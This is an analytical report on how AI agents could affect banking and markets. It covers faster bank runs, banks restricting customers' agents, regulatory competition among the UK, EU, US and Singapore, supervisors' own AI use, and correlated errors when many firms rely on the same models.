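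Regulation may determine whether banks give customers' agents access to their accounts. An American rule of October 2024 would have required banks to share account data, free of charge, with services that customers authorise. A court blocked its enforcement, and the consumer regulator is now reconsidering the ban on fees and who may act for a customer. National Law Review suggests that banks would have a financial reason to let agents in if they could charge them for access.

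For now, the answer is probably both. The Paypers reported that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, which suggests that the security case isn't just an excuse. But banks also told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into products that pay more.

These restrictions are evidence against the claim that competition forces every bank to follow the bank that gives agents the most freedom, because several competitors held back within weeks of each other. Large banks also have an unusual reason to hold back, since they profit from customers who don't move their money. A new bank with few idle deposits has little to lose by accepting agents and could win customers from banks that refuse them, so competition may come from such banks first.

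### Why banks depend on customers who do nothing

A bank borrows from depositors who can withdraw their money at any time and lends to people who repay over many years. This works because most depositors leave their money in the bank, even when they could earn more elsewhere.

Suppose a bank lends £1,000 for twenty years at a fixed 3%. If it pays depositors 0.1%, it earns £29 a year on the loan. If market rates rise and agents demand 4% for the same deposits, the bank loses £10 a year, even if the borrower never misses a payment. The bank can charge more for new loans, but it can't raise the rate on this one.

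Banks survived a similar threat in the 1970s, when money market funds, which invest savers' cash in short-term debt, began to offer better rates than banks could. Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* says banks kept their depositors through customer relationships, but argues that agents are a much more dangerous challenge. Those relationships count for less if an agent, rather than the customer, compares banks.

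Agents that look for yield and agents that react to bad news cause different problems. Agents looking for yield would move deposits out of all banks that pay low interest, probably over months, and much of the money would go to banks that pay more. This would mainly raise banks' funding costs, and perhaps loan rates, while savers would be better off. Bad news about one bank, however, gives every depositor who might lose money a reason to withdraw immediately.

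### From ten days to forty minutes

A hypothetical bank has £10 billion in deposits. It can pay out 20% of them, or £2 billion, at once. The rest is in loans and bonds that take longer to sell.

A rumour spreads, and customers withdraw 2% of the original deposits each day. The bank has ten days to sell assets, borrow from the central bank or find a buyer.

Now suppose agents control 30% of the deposits and all read the same bad news. They try to withdraw £3 billion at an even pace over an hour. The bank's £2 billion runs out after 40 minutes.

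Even a smaller share held by agents shortens the time available. If they hold a% of the deposits and move it at once, and everyone else keeps withdrawing 2% a day, the bank lasts

(20 − a)/2 days, as long as a is below 20

The bank has five days if a is 10 and two and a half if a is 15. Each additional percentage point that agents control shortens that time by half a day. Above 20, the bank fails within the hour.

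The 30% is invented, and today's share must be close to zero at banks that keep agents out. The example also works only if money can leave that fast. Payment systems in some countries run only during set hours, and many banks cap how much a personal customer can send online in a day. With a cap of £25,000, an agent would need four days to move £100,000. A bank that kept 35% ready to pay out would survive the hour even with no cap, but would earn less because it could lend less.

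Customers can already run on a bank quickly without AI agents, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. The Californian bank served technology start-ups and had about $173 billion in deposits at the end of 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold and a plan to raise new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, or about 24% of the deposits. They were ready to withdraw another $100 billion on the morning of 10 March, when regulators closed the bank. In the 2008 run on Washington Mutual, customers withdrew about $17 billion in ten days, or roughly 9% of its deposits.

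If customers had withdrawn money as fast as Silicon Valley Bank's did, the hypothetical bank's 20% would have lasted less than a day. Phones and social media had already eliminated most of the ten days, so agents would cut the time from hours to minutes in a case like this one. But Silicon Valley Bank was unusual because over 90% of its deposits were above the deposit insurance limit and many of its customers took advice from the same few investors. Agents could make runs just as fast at banks with ordinary customers, particularly if many of those customers used similar agents.

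Barr warned in his speech of bank runs that unfold in minutes, before banks can manage their cash or regulators can step in. Even legitimate agents could cause such a run, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Senator Ruben Gallego put a similar scenario to a Treasury nominee, Rebekah Jurata, who committed only to coordinating with other regulators. Nobody has yet reported a bank run caused by agents.

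### When the bank needs an agent too

If a run gives a bank's treasurer 40 minutes to raise cash instead of ten days, she has to act before most of the people who must agree have joined a call. A bank that expects such runs therefore has a reason to let its own agent sell bonds, borrow against assets or raise deposit rates without waiting for her. The bank would be delegating to stay open because its customers had delegated to earn a little more interest.

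This link is a forecast. Barr said in April 2025 that generative AI, which produces text and plans, might become "a competitive necessity" in banking, according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Governor Barr Says Bank-Fintech Partnerships Could Accelerate AI Integration*. But he was talking about AI in general and didn't mention agents that respond to runs.

A fast agent also can't raise money that the bank hasn't arranged in advance. Silicon Valley Bank had pledged few assets to the Federal Reserve as collateral for emergency loans, and it could not transfer more in time. A person can pledge enough assets months ahead, which would help more than fast software.

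The bank's agent could also make a run worse. If it suddenly offers 8% on deposits, customers' agents may read this as a sign of distress and withdraw their customers' money sooner. If it protects the bank by withdrawing money from other banks, it spreads the run to them.

### Would better-informed agents stop running from sound banks?

Danielsson and Uthemann also argued that rivals force banks to adopt AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024), they set out why AI might make crises faster and more severe. On most days a financial firm tries to make a profit, but in a serious shock it tries to survive and must decide whether to stay or run. Firms that stay can profit by buying cheaply if the shock passes, but if it becomes a crisis, those that leave first lose least.

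People take days to collect information, watch others and decide. AI systems could do this in minutes, and each would also try to predict what the others will do. If they all expect the shock to pass, they buy and prices recover quickly, but if they all expect others to run, they run at once. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore argue that AI may calm small shocks and worsen large ones. They reason from incentives and have no record of AI-driven crises to test this against.

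Faster and better information could also make banking safer. People sometimes withdraw their money from a sound bank because they can't tell it from a weak one. An agent could read every bank's financial statements overnight. It would also take into account that a customer whose deposits are fully insured has no need to withdraw them.

Silicon Valley Bank gives this argument some support. Its accounts for the end of 2022 showed that the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than it had paid, and its capital was about $16 billion. Attentive agents might have started withdrawing deposits months earlier, while the bank's managers still had time to raise capital. If the managers had expected agents to react that quickly, they might not have bought so many long-term bonds.

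But the argument works only if a bank's soundness doesn't depend on what depositors do. The bank that lent at 3% is sound as long as its depositors accept 0.1%, but loses money once they demand 4%. Even a bank with excellent loans can't repay all its depositors in the same hour, so an agent that correctly judges the loans to be good will still withdraw if it expects other agents to withdraw.

Agents also make it easier to move money, so smaller doubts about a bank are enough to make customers leave. Suppose a customer has £100,000 above the insurance limit and would lose 20% of it, or £20,000, if the bank failed. If moving the money costs her £100 in time and trouble, she should leave once the chance of failure exceeds 100/20,000, or one in 200. If her agent can move it for £1, that threshold falls to one in 20,000. Better information would keep her money in a sound bank only if it brought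 the agent's estimate of the risk below that level, and few banks could offer such certainty on a day of rumours.

Because moving money costs so little, the agent could also bring it back the next morning, if the bank is still open. Danielsson and Uthemann's argument therefore looks strongest for banks that hold large uninsured deposits and little cash. The case for better information is strongest for insured households, who would lose nothing if the bank failed and whose agents should have that information.

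Barr wants banks to check agents' identities strictly, set technical limits on what they may do and get the customer's explicit consent for each specific action. Consent would also slow a run. If agents monitor 30% of the hypothetical bank's deposits but must ask before moving them, and customers holding half of that money approve within the hour, 15% leaves and the bank survives the hour with 5% to spare. That extra time depends on customers answering slowly, and most people would quickly answer a message that their bank may be failing.

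## Competition among governments

The checks Barr wants on customers' agents would make the agents slower and less convenient. A government that required these checks might worry that payment companies would launch their agents in another country first. Governments also have a reason to give agents more of the government's own work, because the firms they supervise are getting faster.

### Why a country might allow more than it should

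Some financial business moves abroad easily. In the 1960s, American caps on the interest banks could pay helped create a large market for dollar deposits in London. A country that restricts AI agents could similarly lose business to countries with looser rules.

A lenient country may also escape part of the cost when something goes wrong. When the Icelandic bank Landsbanki failed in October 2008, the British government paid about £4.5 billion to British savers with online accounts there, and waited years to recover the money.

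Suppose a country lets banks' agents move larger sums without approval. This attracts business worth £40 million a year in wages and taxes, but adds £100 million a year to the expected losses from agents' failures. The country's net gain is

b − d × ℓ

where b is the new business, ℓ is the added loss and d is the share of that loss that falls at home. Here the country gains if it bears less than 40% of the losses. A small financial centre with mostly foreign customers might bear 20%, in which case it ends up £20 million ahead while other countries lose £80 million. A large economy whose banks mainly serve its own people might bear 70%, and would lose £30 million by being lenient.

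The temptation to loosen rules should therefore be greatest in small financial centres that serve foreigners. Their neighbours lose business to them and still bear part of the losses, so they may loosen their own rules too, much as South had to respond to North.

A lot of finance can't move to another country. A bank that lends to British households generally needs permission from British authorities wherever it has its head office, so it can't escape a British limit on AI agents that make loans by moving to Dublin. Currency trading and digital money are much easier to move, so a minister who fears losing business has a better case for loosening the rules on trading agents than on agents that lend to households.

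### When clear rules attract business

Competition could also lead governments to improve their rules. Most consumers in PYMNTS's survey would not yet let an agent both shop and pay. If a country settled who must compensate a customer for an agent's mistake, more of its people might be willing to try an agent, and payment companies would have a reason to launch there.

Britain shows some sign of this. According to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), firms are uncertain who is liable when an agent makes a payment, what counts as the customer's consent and how to prevent fraud. The plan recommends a "trust framework" with legal rules on liability, a standard way to check an agent's identity, and shared technical standards for authentication. Firms strongly prefer keeping the existing regulatory approach over adding a new set of rules for AI, so they seem to want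 answers to particular questions rather than stricter regulation in general.

A large market's standards can also spread to other markets. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the European Union's influence on companies that sell worldwide. Suppose a supplier sells the same payment agent in a strict market and a lenient one. Following the strict rules in the lenient market would lose it £2 million a year, but maintaining a separate version would cost £3 million a year, so it follows the strict rules in both.

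A large market's rules on agents can spread to other countries, but some spread more easily than others. If a large market requires suppliers to test the underlying AI model against forged invoices, customers everywhere benefit, because suppliers use the same model in many countries. The size of a permission limit largely determines how much an agent can lose, but the limit is only a setting. The supplier can cap payments at £1,000 in one country and £100,000 in another at almost no cost, so a strict limit is unlikely to spread beyond the country that sets it.

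### Growth as a duty of British regulators

In 2023, the UK Parliament gave the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, a secondary objective to support the economy's international competitiveness and growth. They may pursue it only in ways compatible with their main objectives, such as keeping banks sound.

Ministers check that the regulators take this seriously. In *Recommendations for the Prudential Regulation Committee*, Reeves, as Chancellor of the Exchequer, asked for updates on how the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) was putting the objective into practice. In December 2025 the PRA (2025) told the prime minister about a more efficient process for approving banks' models and a new unit to support fast-growing, innovative firms. These steps may help firms that use agents, but they don't give agents any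 new authority.

The government made a more direct request on AI on 28 January 2026, when the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the business secretary, Peter Kyle, asked each regulator to publish a plan by May for enabling safe innovation with AI. In *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle (2026) suggested guidance on existing rules, access to data, and sandboxes where firms could test products. They said in *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation* that they had written to 19 regulators.

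The ministers also asked regulators to make sure their approvals suit products that later change. This matters for agents because a supplier may replace the model behind an agent several times a year. If a regulator rechecks the agent after every change, firms will face long delays. But if an approval stays valid after every change, the agent keeps its authority even though its track record comes from an older model. The ministers didn't say where between these extremes regulators should settle.

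Regulators must report each year on how their approach has enabled innovation and growth, and on what they could change to remove barriers. The ministers did not ask them to count losses or the dangerous products they had stopped, so a regulator that prevents a disaster has less to report than one that helps ten firms launch a product. The ministers did write, however, that adoption relies on public confidence in AI's safety.

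Kendall and Kyle justified their request by citing growth and productivity. They named no other country, and none of this evidence shows that Britain feared a particular rival. The government's adoption plan, published on 14 July, goes further. It calls scaling up AI in finance "a strategic imperative for UK growth, competitiveness, and financial resilience" and sets out the aim of making Britain a global leader. Because the plan consists of recommendations, many of them addressed to the government itself, it is better evidence of the reasons given for adoption than of what ministers have decided.

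The FCA also considered competition with other countries. Credit Connect's *FCA review to consider how AI impacts financial services* lists British competitiveness among the subjects of the Mills Review. In *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services*, Mills (2026) hoped his recommendations would help the FCA keep a leading role in shaping AI-enabled finance. That role could involve setting safety standards as easily as permitting more uses of AI.

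British banks also face competition at home from general-purpose chatbots, which advise people on savings and mortgages without the duties that a bank has when it advises a customer. The adoption plan cites the Mills Review's finding that around 26% of people trust such tools for financial advice, although few realise that they may have no formal route to compensation. The government could remove the banks' disadvantage by regulating the chatbots or by relaxing the rules for banks. The plan recommends that the FCA review the problem first, and it favours safeguards for AI services, which would bring the chatbots closer to the banks' standard.

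### "Wait and see"

While ministers were asking for faster adoption, members of Parliament complained that regulators did too little about the risks. In *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, the Treasury Committee accused the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA, whose work it examines, of a risky "wait and see" approach. All three rejected the description, according to Financial Institutions News' *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* (2026), and the Treasury said it supports safe adoption but not adoption at any cost.

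On 1 April, Sarah Breeden replied for the Bank in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She listed a discussion paper in 2022, principles for managing the risk of banks' models in 2023, a survey, roundtables, the AI Consortium and joint work with foreign authorities. Most of these are ways to learn about AI or explain existing rules. They counter the charge that the Bank has been idle, but are weaker evidence on whether it has limited what agents may do.

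Her answers to two of the committee's requests show the difference:

- The committee wanted stress tests designed around AI. Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable, and said that the Bank was studying scenarios and adding AI to its tests of cyber and operational problems. It was also working on simulations of trading agents that might all buy or sell together. She didn't promise a separate stress test for AI.
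- The committee wanted the Treasury to name the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of 2026. These are suppliers that British authorities may oversee directly because many financial firms depend on them. The rules had been in place since November 2024, but Breeden confirmed that the Treasury had not yet named any company. The Treasury expected to make its first decisions during 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026).

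The Bank argues that firms had not yet adopted generative AI or agents in a way that threatened the whole system. If that is right, waiting for evidence was sensible, and a strict rule written in 2023 would probably have been about chatbots. But Breeden also wrote that the risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly". Waiting is safe only if the Bank can write and enforce a rule before many firms depend on what the rule would forbid. The critical third party rules give some reason to doubt that it can, because well over a year after they became final, nobody had used them.

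On the same day, the Bank also sent ministers its plan for enabling AI. Breeden wrote it with Woods, who ran the PRA, and it repeated much of what she had told the committee, often word for word (Breeden and Woods, 2026). They added that most firms at the Bank's roundtables saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI, and they promised to report each year on innovation and growth.

The letters differ slightly. Breeden told the committee that AI would be a subject of "exploration and scrutiny" in the PRA's talks with firms, while the letter to ministers mentions only "exploration". The warning that risks might rise rapidly appears only in the letter to the committee. The differences may just be because ministers had asked about innovation and the committee about risk. Still, a regulator that answers to both has to please people who want different things, and only ministers had asked for an annual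 report.

The two letters don't show that rivalry with other countries made the Bank more lenient. Breeden told both audiences that competitiveness was one of the aims, but the Bank could have held back from new rules because agents were new and firms were using them cautiously. Breeden has since suggested, in June, that agents may need new forms of governance, while the July plan called for faster adoption. If regulatory competition were the main influence on British authorities, one would expect them to have moved only towards leniency.

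### What other countries' officials say

Other governments also combine arguments about safety, growth and rivalry. The table separates the reasons officials gave from the conclusions others drew, because it is easy to assume that a country relaxed a rule to keep up with its neighbours.

| Place | What the authorities did or proposed | Did officials cite rivalry between countries? |
|---|---|---|
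| United Kingdom | Asked 19 regulators to enable AI, and published a plan for its adoption in finance | Not in the January request. The July plan cites competitiveness and global leadership |
| European Union | Delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses | Competitiveness was a general aim, but late technical standards were the main reason for the delay |
| United States | Published a White House plan to speed up AI | Yes, for AI in general. Barr did not cite it when he worried about weaker safeguards in finance |
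| Singapore | Proposed guidelines on AI risk that include agents | Not as the reason for the guidelines, though its regulator has a duty to develop a competitive financial centre |

The EU's AI Act sets strict duties for uses it classes as high-risk, including judging whether a person is creditworthy. The EU has delayed these duties until December 2027. When the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, it cited the late arrival of the technical standards that companies need in order to comply, and presented the change as part of a programme to simplify rules and make Europe more competitive.

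The delay has a limited effect on agents' control of money. An agent that scores people for loans could fall under the high-risk duties, but the Act doesn't list paying invoices, managing a company's cash or trading shares as high-risk. Even without the delay, a bank in Frankfurt would have had much the same freedom to let an agent pay its suppliers.

In a December 2025 article carried by The Star, Reuters judged that British banks were ahead of European rivals in trials of agents for customers, partly because of the FCA's approach. It also reported that the AI Act had created uncertainty about how the EU would treat agents in finance. NatWest, Lloyds and Starling told Reuters they were working with the FCA to prepare trials with retail customers. This suggests that a helpful regulator can speed up trials, but it isn't evidence that any bank moved its business to Britain or that the FCA offered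 help to attract business.

The United States has an official policy of competing with other countries in AI generally. The White House's AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, proposed places where companies could test AI with help from agencies such as the SEC, but finance is only a small part of the plan. The UK's technology secretary used similar language in a progress report on the government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, describing AI as a driver of "economic strength and hard power", though she was not writing about finance.

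At a panel in Singapore in November 2025, Barr worried that the United States would "lower our guardrails in a way that opens us up to too much risk" (Bloomberg Law, *Fed's Barr Calls for Guardrails as Financial Sector Adopts AI*, 2025). He said he meant only the United States. In the published part of the remark, he doesn't blame competition from other countries, so it isn't evidence that governments are competing with each other.

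Earlier that year, Barr (2025) warned in *Artificial Intelligence* that financial companies without a banking licence might adopt AI faster and take more risks with it. Banks might then follow more aggressively than they otherwise would. If so, an American regulator could face demands for looser rules even if no other country had changed its own.

He also said that the frameworks for managing model risk might need an update. The main American guidance when he spoke dated from 2011 and defined a model as a quantitative method that turns data into estimates. That definition clearly covers a system that estimates a borrower's chance of default. If an agent then uses the estimate to approve the loan and send the money, the definition doesn't obviously cover those steps. A bank could therefore test the estimate thoroughly without having tested any limit on what the agent can pay out.

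Singapore is a useful test of the theory because small financial centres like it should be the most tempted to be lenient. Its regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, is legally required to develop the country as an internationally competitive financial centre. Yet in November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover all financial institutions and explicitly include agents. It may believe that careful rules attract business. But the guidelines might also turn out to be easy to meet, so the proposal alone doesn't show whether Singapore is competing by raising its standards.

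The evidence for regulatory competition would be strong if, after firms had threatened to leave, a government raised the amount that agents may pay without approval and cited another country's higher limit. None of the official statements above describes such a change.

### Supervisors try to keep up

When Sheldon Mills told the Financial Times in July 2026 that regulators were in an arms race, he meant a race to keep up with the financial industry rather than with other governments. PYMNTS reports that he wanted financial regulators to adopt AI to match the "speed, pace and scale of change" in the industry, and to find and deal with risks. He also asked for more regulation. FStech's *UK watchdog seeks stronger AI powers for financial services oversight* reports that he wanted the FCA to review within three to six months whether chatbots that give financial guidance should come under its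 authority.

The simplest argument for faster supervision is that there are so many firms to check. The FCA plans to have its "market first responder" agent help supervise around 9,000 small firms. If 30 people each checked one firm a day, they would need 300 working days to check them all. A firm whose agent began misreporting trades in January might go unnoticed until the following year.

An agent could check all the firms overnight and pass the suspicious cases to those 30 people. Suppose ten firms have a serious problem, and the agent flags nine of them along with 1% of the rest. The staff would have about 99 cases to review, or three or four each. The agent would miss one troubled firm, and the staff would spend most of their time on false alarms, but within days they would find nine problems that might otherwise have taken months to find.

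The comparison with an arms race is misleading in one respect, because a supervisor can order the banks it oversees to slow down, which a country can't do with a hostile army. If the supervisor's staff need an hour to look into an unusual transfer, it can require agents to hold large transfers for an hour instead of speeding up its own review.

But a government that fears losing business to other countries will be reluctant to impose the delay, which leaves faster supervision as its only option. So the two pressures can reinforce each other even though they have different causes. Jon Danielsson's claim that supervisors have no choice but to go along with AI is true only if they have already ruled out slowing firms down.

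Central banks also have ordinary reasons to use AI, such as saving staff time. In *AI and Central Banking*, Barr (2025) argued that central banks need to "keep up" by adopting AI faster in their own operations. He said that AI makes the Federal Reserve more productive and may also help it understand AI's effects on the economy and the banking system. He didn't present other central banks as competitors.

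### Watching money and moving it

Authorities describe much more modest uses of AI so far than talk of an arms race suggests. The Bank of England uses it to help forecast economic growth and spot banks that may get into trouble, Breeden told the committee. Its staff have ready-made assistants that summarise documents, take notes and write code, and the PRA is exploring language models that extract data or let supervisors question the data in ordinary English. At the Federal Reserve, Barr described AI that helps with writing and research, translates old computer code and writes tests for new code.

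These systems inform people or help them work. Most seem to be assistants rather than agents, and none commits money. The FCA's first responder will do more of the supervision by itself, but it will also have no funds to spend.

The Bank of England, the FCA and the Federal Reserve are among the authorities most eager to publicize their use of AI, but none of them describes an AI agent that is allowed to move public money. What they report does not support the claim that governments are already letting agents control public funds. A treasury or central bank somewhere could still have given an agent a small budget without much publicity, for example to pay routine tax refunds.

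A supervisor's agent could do serious harm without controlling any funds. If it could freeze a bank's outgoing payments when it suspected fraud, a false alarm might convince depositors that the bank was failing and start a run. The agent could save time by acting alone, but a person who checked the alarm for five minutes might prevent the run.

Faster bank runs could eventually give a central bank a reason to let AI agents make decisions about money too. In the earlier example, customers' agents try to withdraw £3 billion within an hour from a bank that can pay out only £2 billion. The central bank would have 40 minutes to decide whether to lend the other £1 billion. An agent could read the bank's accounts and approve the loan in seconds, but taxpayers might bear the loss if the agent were wrong.

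Ordinary software can provide most of that speed. Suppose that, months earlier, the bank had pledged assets worth £1.25 billion and the central bank had agreed to lend up to 80% of their value. A fixed program could release the £1 billion as soon as the bank asked for it. People would have had time to inspect the assets and make the difficult decisions in advance. An agent's judgement would help only if the bank had pledged too little, which is also when a mistake would cost the public most.

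## Common models and correlated decisions in markets

In the 40-minute bank run, agents holding 30% of the deposits read the same bad news and all decided to withdraw. If they had differed, some would have withdrawn later and others might have stayed. Market prices also depend on variety, because a seller needs someone who wants to buy. Economists call behaviour correlated when separate actors do similar things at the same time, whether or not they communicate. Sarah Breeden worries that trading agents will all respond alike to the same prompts and so "amplify volatility in stress", according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*.

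### Why rivals buy the same model

Suppose 100 investment firms want an AI model to estimate what a share is worth. Model A's estimates are typically off by £10 and model B's by £10.50, so every firm that compares them buys A. But then all the firms make the same mistake at the same time, and the average estimate across the market is also off by £10. If half of them used B, and B's mistakes were unrelated to A's, many mistakes would cancel out and the average would typically be off by only about £7.25. But each firm that used B would have a slightly worse model and would not be paid for the variety it added to the market.

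Competing firms also become more alike because they hire each other's staff, buy from the same vendors and copy whatever seems to have worked. A manager who chose the market leader can also defend that choice more easily after a loss, which is the motive for herding that Scharfstein and Stein described.

Buying models from different suppliers may prevent fewer shared mistakes than one would hope, because the leading models were trained on much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. It is therefore optimistic to assume that two suppliers' models make unrelated mistakes, and more so as both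 models improve.

Trading gives firms a strong reason to differ. If fifty funds spot the same underpriced share, the first few to buy push up its price and leave little profit for the rest. A fund therefore guards any signal that nobody else has. But it gains very little from an unusual cloud provider or an unusual rule for cutting risk, so firms that trade on quite different ideas can still end up with the same cloud providers and similar risk rules.

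### A hundred agents that count as three

Suppose N agents each estimate the value of a share. Each agent's error has variance s², the square of its typical size, and any two agents' errors have correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average error is then

s² × [1/N + (1 − 1/N) × r]

The formula follows from the variance of the sum of the agents' errors, which has N terms of s², one for each agent, and N(N − 1) terms of r × s², one for each ordered pair of agents. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average. As N grows, the agents' independent errors cancel out, but their shared error remains. With 100 agents, the variance is 0.01s² when r is 0 and 0.307s² when r is 0.3.

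If each agent is typically off by £10, the market's average estimate is typically off by:

| Number of agents | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £3.16 | £4.36 | £6.08 |
| 100 | £1.00 | £3.30 | £5.54 |
| 1,000 | £0.32 | £3.18 | £5.48 |

When the correlation between agents' errors (r) is 0.3, the average of a hundred agents' estimates is about as accurate as the average of three independent ones. Adding another 900 agents reduces the average's typical error by 6p, while cutting r to 0.1 reduces it by more than £2.

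The value 0.3 is only an illustration. The formula also treats all agents as equally accurate and equally large, but in a real market the errors of a few big investors count for much more.

People's errors are correlated too, since analysts read the same newspapers and took the same courses. Replacing them with agents whose errors are more correlated can still make prices more accurate, provided that the agents are enough better individually. If 100 analysts are typically off by £15 with r at 0.2, their average is typically off by £6.84. Replacing them with the agents above, at £10 and 0.3, reduces that error to £5.54. But if the agents were typically off by £13, the error would rise to £7.20.

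Agents can make similar trades without sharing an error. When a company admits to fraud, every sensible agent sells its shares. A supervisor who sees a hundred agents sell at once can't tell from the trades alone whether they are right or are all making the same mistake.

### How concentrated the suppliers are

The 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA gives some idea of how much UK firms share. Lewis Silkin reports the 2026 figures in the table, and the Bank of England reports the 2024 figures.

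| Measure | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems that third parties supply | About 33% | 39% |
| High-materiality AI systems that third parties supply | – | 53% |
| Top three cloud providers' share of reported relationships | 73% | 79% |
| Top three model providers' share of reported relationships | 44% | 54% |

All the shares rose, but the respondents and some of the questions changed between the surveys. For instance, the 2026 figure for models covers companies that provide access to a model over the internet, which may be a narrower group than in 2024.

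The share of decisions is also hard to infer from the share of relationships. A small insurer's contract for a coding assistant may count as much as a large bank's contract for a system that prices loans. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of firms used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. These figures add up to 183%, so many firms use several suppliers. Those firms could switch some work if one supplier failed, but they are also exposed to more than one supplier's mistakes.

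The cloud figure is higher than the model figure, but it matters less for correlated decisions because agents stop when a cloud company fails, while agents that share a faulty model keep acting and go wrong in the same direction. A stopped agent can still do harm if its firm depends on it to sell or pay, but people notice that it has stopped.

Firms may be slow to notice a faulty model. 77% of firms said they relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems built in-house, compared with 24% for systems from outside. 凤凰网 reports that 81% of firms depend mainly on the supplier's assurances, and warns that a faulty update could make several firms' trading systems miscalculate risk at the same time. Only a minority of firms had tested how they would leave a cloud supplier.

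### How one sale causes the next

A large sale lowers the price, an effect known as price impact. That lower price can then cause other agents to sell.

Suppose that every £1 billion of sales lowers share prices by 1%, and that every 1% fall leads agents to sell another £0.8 billion. Bad news takes 2% off prices. The agents sell £1.6 billion, which takes off another 1.6%, so they sell £1.28 billion more, and so on. Each round is smaller than the last, and the total comes to

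total fall = first fall/(1 − k)

where k is the further fall that each 1% fall causes. With k at 0.8, a 2% fall becomes 10%. If half of the agents followed rules that told them to hold on, k would be 0.4 and prices would fall only 3.3%. With k at 1 or above, the selling doesn't settle until the sellers have nothing left or new buyers arrive.

AI agents can sell at the same time even when they assess investments differently. One fund's agent might buy bank stocks while another's avoids them, but if both must cut their holdings when prices swing by more than 3% a day, both will sell together. Setting different limits for the two funds would help even if their agents ran on the same AI model, while using different models with the same limit would not.

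Human-designed programs have already produced something like this. In August 2007, several American hedge funds that picked shares by computer lost a great deal of money within days. Khandani and Lo, in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, reconstructed a simple strategy similar to theirs. Without any borrowed money, it lost nearly 7% in three days and recovered most of the loss on the fourth. They suggested that at least one large fund had sold in a hurry, causing losses at funds with similar holdings, which then sold too. The evidence was indirect because the funds' trades were private. The funds seem to have held much the same shares, even though they were rivals that kept their formulas secret and had good reason to differ.

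### From model risk to systemic risk

Banks manage model risk (the risk that a model they rely on is wrong) one model at a time. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) examine what happens when many firms rely on the same model. Sriram Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Seung Jung Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper is a preliminary draft and gives only their own views.

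They begin with a formula that banks use for loans, in which the expected loss is the chance of default times the share of the money lost times the amount lent. Their version for a single agent is

expected harm = chance of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

where the blast radius is how much the action can reach. If one action in 100,000 is harmful, destroys half of what it touches and can reach £2 million, the expected harm is £10 per action. A firm can bring this down with a better model or a tighter permission limit.

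Nagaraj and Lee next consider many agents built on one foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which companies build different products. Suppose each firm has a 1% chance a year of a fault that costs it £1 million. Each firm loses an average of £10,000 a year whether the faults are separate or shared, but losses in the worst years are very different. If the faults are separate, the average loss per firm in the worst 1% of years is about £44,000 with 100 firms and about £13,000 with 10,000. If all the firms share one fault, that average is £1 million regardless of the number of firms. This is the same floor as in the formula for average errors, and they prove a general version of it.

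Faults can also spread from agent to agent. If each faulty agent corrupts 0.5 others on average, a single fault leads to an average of two faulty agents in total. If each corrupts 0.9 others, the total is ten. If the average is above one, the fault can spread through much of the system. Firms can lower the average by cutting the links through which agents instruct each other, but this doesn't help with a fault in the shared model, because every agent already has it.

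Agents built on different models may also start to act alike if they watch each other. Nagaraj and Lee show that agents that defer more to their peers under stress acquire a common factor even without a shared shock. A market that is diverse on a calm day could therefore be much less diverse in a panic, and correlations measured in good times would understate how closely agents' decisions match under stress.

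A shared model is also a better target for attackers. Suppose an attack costs £5 million to develop and earns £100,000 from each agent it works on. It is profitable only if more than 50 agents share the weakness. Each new firm that adopts the model makes the attack more attractive, but doesn't bear the losses this may cause other firms. Firms therefore spend too little on prevention, much like the ten banks that shared their losses.

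Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove the common risk, and that the only remedy is to limit dependence on any single model beforehand. Part of that conclusion follows fairly directly from their assumption that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. But institutions can often choose whether an action is reversible. A bank can make large payments reversible for an hour by holding them for that long, and exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the flash crash. The numbers in Nagaraj and Lee's model are also illustrative, and they leave fitting them to real data to later work. They have shown that diversification can't protect the system from a fault that hits everyone, but how likely such a fault is remains an open question.

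### Language models in a herding experiment

Lee also worked with Hansen on a Federal Reserve study, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), which gave a more reassuring result. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with finance professionals, but used language models instead of people.

In one model of herding, traders deal in an asset that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint about the value that is right 70% of the time. They trade one after another, and the price adjusts after each trade. The first purchase raises it from 50 to 70, and a second raises it to about 84. If the third trader's hint points to 0, it cancels one of the two earlier hints that pointed to 100. The asset is then worth 70 to this trader, who should sell at 84. A trader who buys anyway because the others bought is herding.

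The professionals made the rational choice about half the time, while the models made it from about 60% to well over 90% of the time, depending on the model. The models mostly relied on their own hints and herded less than people did. In another version, where following the others can be profitable, the models did follow when Hansen and Lee explicitly told them to maximise profit. The models also showed some human-like biases.

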